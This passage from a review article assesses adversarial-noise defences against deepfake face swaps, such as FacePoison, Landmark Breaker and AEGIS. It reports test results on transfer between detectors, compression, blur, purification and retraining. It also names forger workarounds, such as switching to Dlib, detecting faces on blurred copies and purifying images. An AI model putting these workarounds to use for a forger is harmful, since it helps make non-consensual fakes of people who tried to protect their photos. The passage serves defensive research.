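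Landmark Breaker would need separate tests like those Zhu and colleagues later ran for FacePoison. The group could protect only the source person's training photos, train a model on them, and then give it clean footage of someone else.

Red Sky Alliance's *When Your Photo Stops Being Yours* describes PhantomSeal, a defence by Liangqin Ren of the University of Kansas and colleagues that aims to protect both a person's face and the scene around it.

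## What weakens the protection once an image is online

In most of the tests so far, the researchers computed the protective noise on the same detector or extractor that the face-swap software used, and nobody altered the image afterwards. People who post a photo can't count on either condition, because the forger chooses the software, the platform compresses the file, and anyone who suspects the noise is there can try to remove it.

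### When the forger uses a different network

Landmark Breaker's noise hardly works on extractors other than the one it was computed on. When Sun and colleagues computed noise on FAN, FAN's average landmark error rose to 0.87, but HRNet's was only 0.05. Noise computed on HRNet raised FAN's error from 0.03 to 0.04.

The group tried two methods that often help noise transfer between image classifiers. One randomly resizes and pads the image in every round, so that the noise depends less on exact pixel positions. The other alternates between updates with and without momentum. With noise generated using FAN, HRNet's error was still only 0.03 and 0.04. Both methods also weakened the noise against FAN itself, reducing its error from 0.87 to 0.22 and 0.24. Sun and colleagues suspect that the methods failed because the noise has to displace many landmarks at once.

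Yang and Kikuchi of Meiji University also found that noise from one extractor has little effect on another, so they computed a single noise pattern on FAN and HRNet together. But a change that misleads one network can help the other. Suppose HRNet's gradient for a pixel's red, green and blue values is (1, 0, 0) and FAN's is (−1, 1, 0). Adding them gives (0, 1, 0), so the red change that would have misled HRNet is lost. When the gradients conflict like this, the software first removes the part of FAN's gradient that opposes HRNet's, which leaves (0, 1, 0) for FAN and a total of (1, 1, 0).

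This correction helped only slightly, raising the error from 0.763 to 0.771 on FAN and from 0.420 to 0.426 on HRNet. The combined noise disrupted both extractors, but Yang and Kikuchi had full access to both, so the experiment did not test an unfamiliar one. They describe the improvement in transfer as limited.

Face detectors are more alike, since most use one of a few standard base networks. In the 2019 tests by Li, Yang and colleagues, noise designed to fool one VGG16-based detector lowered another VGG16-based detector's data utility quality from 0.81 to 0.02. Noise designed to fool a ResNet50-based detector lowered that score only to 0.71.

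They also tested the gray-box setting by retraining two detectors on additional photos. They added a little randomness to each gradient so that the noise would depend less on a network's exact parameters. Noise computed on the original detectors lowered the retrained versions' scores from 0.84 to −2.11 and from 0.91 to −1.85, so retraining a standard detector is not enough to escape the noise.

For the black-box setting, Lyu's team computed one noise pattern on four detectors by adding up their objectives. The scores of three detectors outside this group fell from 0.87, 0.93 and 0.94 to −1.72, −0.26 and −0.47. The noise was also more visible than noise computed on one detector, with an SSIM between the protected and original images of 0.91, compared with 0.96 to 0.98.

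These three detectors were partly familiar because they used VGG16 or ResNet50, base networks that were also in the group of four. Decoys that a forger could filter out may also account for much of the drop.

FacePoison attacks the base network directly, which should help its noise work on other detectors. The table shows the F1 scores that Zhu and colleagues measured when they computed the noise on one detector and tested it on all five. Lower scores mean better protection.

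| Detector tested | No noise | RetinaFace noise | YOLO5Face noise | PyramidBox noise | S3FD noise | DSFD noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaFace | 94.0% | 0.6% | 84.2% | 76.8% | 66.9% | 70.6% |
| YOLO5Face | 98.4% | 89.8% | 0.3% | 72.2% | 77.3% | 70.3% |
| PyramidBox | 98.7% | 97.6% | 97.1% | 0.4% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| S3FD | 98.0% | 96.4% | 97.0% | 8.3% | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| DSFD | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% | 2.9% | 16.5% | 5.0% |

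The larger face detectors, PyramidBox, S3FD and DSFD, all use VGG16, and noise from any of them disrupts the other two. RetinaFace and YOLO5Face use smaller networks designed to run quickly. Noise from these two lowers the larger detectors' scores by at most 1.6 points, while noise from the larger detectors lowers the smaller ones' scores by about 17 to 28 points. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the smaller networks are too simple to produce noise that transfers to other detectors. Sharing VGG16 probably matters too, but all the larger detectors use it, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

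A defender who can compute noise on only one detector should therefore choose a large one. Even then, a forger who switches to RetinaFace or YOLO5Face gets a score of at least 66.9 percent. The defender has to choose the noise before posting the photos, and the forger can then try several detectors on them and keep the best results.

### Compression, resizing and blur

Platforms usually compress images and videos, which discards fine detail and can remove some of the noise. Sun and colleagues measured how far Landmark Breaker still displaced the landmarks after compression. They saved frames as JPEG files at two quality settings, and also turned them into an MPEG-4 video, which they compressed again with H.264.

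| Landmark error after | FAN | HRNet | AVS-SAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| MPEG-4 video | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| MPEG-4, then H.264 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.89 |

Compression hardly weakens the noise's effect on AVS-SAN but removes most of its effect on HRNet. With HRNet, the fakes' SSIM rose from 0.67 to 0.87 after double video compression and to 0.92 after JPEG compression at quality 50. Fakes scored between 0.87 and 0.89 when uncompressed noise failed to move the landmarks, so compression leaves very little of the protection. Someone who wants to protect a video would need to know which extractor the forger will use, and even that would not help much if it is HRNet.

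Momentum was more useful in the tests with compression than in those without. After double video compression, FAN's error was 0.60 with momentum and 0.26 without it. For videos that people intend to post, this supports the group's preference for momentum.

JPEG compression also weakened the 2019 attack on face detectors. The attack withstood more compression on the two VGG16 detectors than on the two that used ResNet. Adding random noise weakened it slowly, but blurring weakened it more. Li, Yang and colleagues blurred images by averaging each pixel with its neighbors in a 5-by-5 square, and the protection had almost no effect once the blur's standard deviation was above 2 pixels.

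FacePoison seems sturdier. At JPEG quality 50, the detectors' F1 scores were still only around 10 percent. Shrinking the images to as little as half their size made little difference, and the protection also withstood mild blurring and added random noise. When Zhu and colleagues simulated the processing that Facebook and Twitter apply to uploaded pictures, the highest F1 score was 5.9 percent, compared with 5.0 percent before. They did this offline because the platforms limit uploads, so the result depends on how accurate the simulation was.

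These tests used noise made for the detector being tested. A real photo may be compressed by Facebook and then scanned by a detector the noise wasn't made for. Results for each problem alone don't show how well the noise works when both occur. Noise that only partly disrupts a detector to begin with may be easier to defeat.

A face-swap model needs sharp faces, but the forger can still get them by running the detector on a blurred copy and using the box positions to crop the faces from the sharp original. The same method works for landmarks. The crops would still contain the noise, but it was meant to mislead the detector or extractor and may have little effect on the face-swap model.

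### Removing the noise on purpose

Zhu and colleagues also tested a purifying network, a program trained to remove adversarial noise from images. It raised the detectors' F1 scores from 0.3–5.0 percent to 54.5–86.2 percent. They conclude that the defence still has an effect, and these scores are indeed lower than the detectors' scores on clean images, which are at least 94.0 percent.

The remaining effect may be too small to matter to a forger, though. After purification, DSFD scored 81.7 percent. If it misses faces about as often as it reports false ones, roughly 18 of every 100 crops in the face set are wrong. In the group's training experiment, poisoning 20 percent of the faces had little or no measurable effect on the fakes. A forger who purifies the photos and uses DSFD or PyramidBox could therefore probably train a model almost normally. RetinaFace recovered much less, to 54.5 percent,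 but a forger can choose another detector.

In 2019, Li, Yang and colleagues wrote that they expected forgers to develop operations that destroy or weaken the protective noise. Zhu and colleagues list such countermeasures among their method's limitations.

### Software that the noise was not designed for

Besides its landmark extractor, Dlib has a face detector that uses support vector machines, another simple form of machine learning, instead of a neural network. Zhu and colleagues say their method has difficulty affecting such programs. Effective noise is harder to create for these programs because they have far fewer adjustable numbers than a neural network.

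Li, Yang and colleagues expected neural detectors to replace the older ones, but as with landmark extractors, a forger with clear photos may not need the extra accuracy. Sun and colleagues use Dlib as their example when describing how deepfake software finds faces. Li, Yang and colleagues used Dlib's detections as the correct answers for one of their test collections, a set of 600 single-face images. Switching to Dlib may therefore be the simplest way around the defence for ordinary portraits, and it requires no knowledge of how the noise works.

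Zhu and colleagues say their method cannot stop programs that generate entire faces or face editing programs, which change features such as hair color or age. They suggest that future defenses could both disrupt the detector and interfere with how the generator represents a face.

### Attacking the generator itself

Many other groups compute noise that spoils the generator's output rather than the detector's. CMUA uses one noise pattern for every photo, computed to disrupt several face-editing models. DF-RAP produces noise meant to survive the compression that social networks apply.

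Zhu and colleagues compared CMUA and DF-RAP with FacePoison on Celeb-DF. When they protected the source person's photo with CMUA or DF-RAP, SimSwap's fakes had an SSIM of at least 99.4 percent, so the noise changed almost nothing. With FacePoison, the SSIM was between 47.5 and 88.9 percent, depending on the detector. When they protected the target footage instead, the SSIM was about 88 percent with CMUA and 91 percent with DF-RAP, which was no better protection than random noise. With FacePoison, it was between 14.1 and 33.4 percent.

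The test conditions favor FacePoison. Zhu and colleagues note that CMUA and DF-RAP target the generator's output and do not fully fit a test built around face detection. They also applied CMUA's published noise pattern and DF-RAP's ready-trained noise generator to face-swap models that the original studies had not used, while FacePoison's noise matched the detector in each test. These results show that CMUA and DF-RAP can fail on unfamiliar generators, but not how well FacePoison works against an unfamiliar detector.

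Other groups have reported very different results for DF-RAP. In *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that DF-RAP succeeded on 98.92 percent of SimSwap fakes but only 0.60 percent of InfoSwap fakes, where success meant changing the fake by more than a fixed amount. This suggests that a defence that works against one generator can be nearly useless against another, much as Landmark Breaker's noise fails on a different extractor. It also shows how much a method's score depends on how researchers apply it and what they count as success.

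Huang and colleagues' own method changes broad patterns of light and color and leaves fine detail mostly alone. It succeeded on 80.65 percent of SimSwap fakes and 40.35 percent of UniFace fakes. Its results were more consistent than DF-RAP's, but it alters the target image, so it does not protect the source person.

### Newer generators and better transfer

Some newer face-swap software uses diffusion models, which create a picture by removing noise step by step. *My Face Is Mine, Not Yours* (2025) presents a defence against diffusion-based swaps and reports that it still works after JPEG compression, blurring and purification. Purification weakened FacePoison more than any other countermeasure, but the two defences were tested against different purifiers and face-swap models, so the results are not directly comparable.

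Visible noise remains a problem for these newer methods. *Beauty and the Beast* (2026) alternates between computing the noise and editing facial features, so that the edits repair distortions the noise causes. *SRAP* (2026) looks for the parts of a face that matter most to a person's identity and removes noise components that contribute little to the protection.

*SRAP* also describes an earlier defence called FaceShield, which attacks a diffusion model's attention mechanism, the part that determines which pieces of information the model combines. FaceShield also attacks widely used programs that extract facial features. The reasoning is similar to FacePoison's, since both target components that many face programs share. Unlike the work of Lyu's group, the other defences against diffusion-based swaps concentrate on the swap itself.

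*Diffusion-Guided Adversarial Perturbation Injection for Generalizable Defense Against Facial Manipulations* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, a method that rebuilds the photo with a diffusion model and adds the protective changes during the rebuilding steps. It does not build on the attacks on detectors or landmarks.

AEGIS can work without access to a generator's internals if it can send images to the generator and receive the outputs. It submits slightly different versions of a photo and uses the outputs to estimate which changes disrupt the fake most. In this setting, it succeeded on 72 percent of SimSwap fakes, while an earlier black-box method, RUIP, succeeded on none. It succeeded every time on Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates new pictures of a given person.

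For SimSwap, the protection counted as successful if a face recognition program gave the fake a low similarity score with the person in the original photo. This measure is closer to what a victim cares about than SSIM is. The protection was fairly visible, though, with an SSIM of 0.89 between the protected and original photos.

The black-box results also depend on the defender knowing which generator the forger will use and being able to test images on it. Li, Xue and colleagues tested whether noise computed on one of three face-editing models also worked on the others, and it succeeded in 28.0 to 86.4 percent of cases. They did not run this test on face-swap models.

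### When the forger retrains the model

A forger can also collect protected photos and train the generator on them. Noise that targets only the generator does not stop the face detector, so the protected faces still enter the training data. The generator then learns to treat the noise as a normal part of a face.

*Boosting Active Defense Persistence*, which Yuezun Li co-wrote, builds on FacePoison to prevent this. Its defence first computes noise that distorts the generator's output. It then adds noise against face detectors at the pixels where the first noise is weak, so that the two interfere less. If the forger tries to retrain, the detector noise is supposed to spoil the new set of training faces.

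The experiments retrained two generators entirely on protected images. With CMUA, the average SSIM rose from 0.59 to 0.77 after retraining, so the models had largely adapted to the noise. With the two-stage defence, it fell from 0.40 to 0.26 because retraining had damaged the generators so much that they also produced worse results from clean photos. A forger who noticed this could go back to the old generator, but would then face the first kind of noise again.

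The two kinds of noise still share the same small allowance of pixel changes, so strengthening one can weaken the other. At the setting the researchers chose, S3FD's F1 score fell to 23 percent and DSFD's to 29 percent, but RetinaFace still scored 77 percent. Giving the detector noise a larger share reduced S3FD's score to 3 percent, but the defense then failed completely against two of the four generators. These generators edit features such as hair color and age, so the experiments do not show how well the approach works on face swaps.

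The same paper tested its own re-implementation of FacePoison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos. RetinaFace, S3FD and DSFD still scored between 86 and 96 percent, whereas Zhu and colleagues had reduced them to 5.0 percent or less on WIDER. FacePoison normally computes new noise for each photo, while the two-stage defence computes a single pattern from 128 images and applies it to every photo. If the re-implementation also used a single pattern, it would have been much weaker, which could explain the difference. CelebA's photos are also closely cropped around one large face, which may be harder to hide than the faces in WIDER's more varied scenes.
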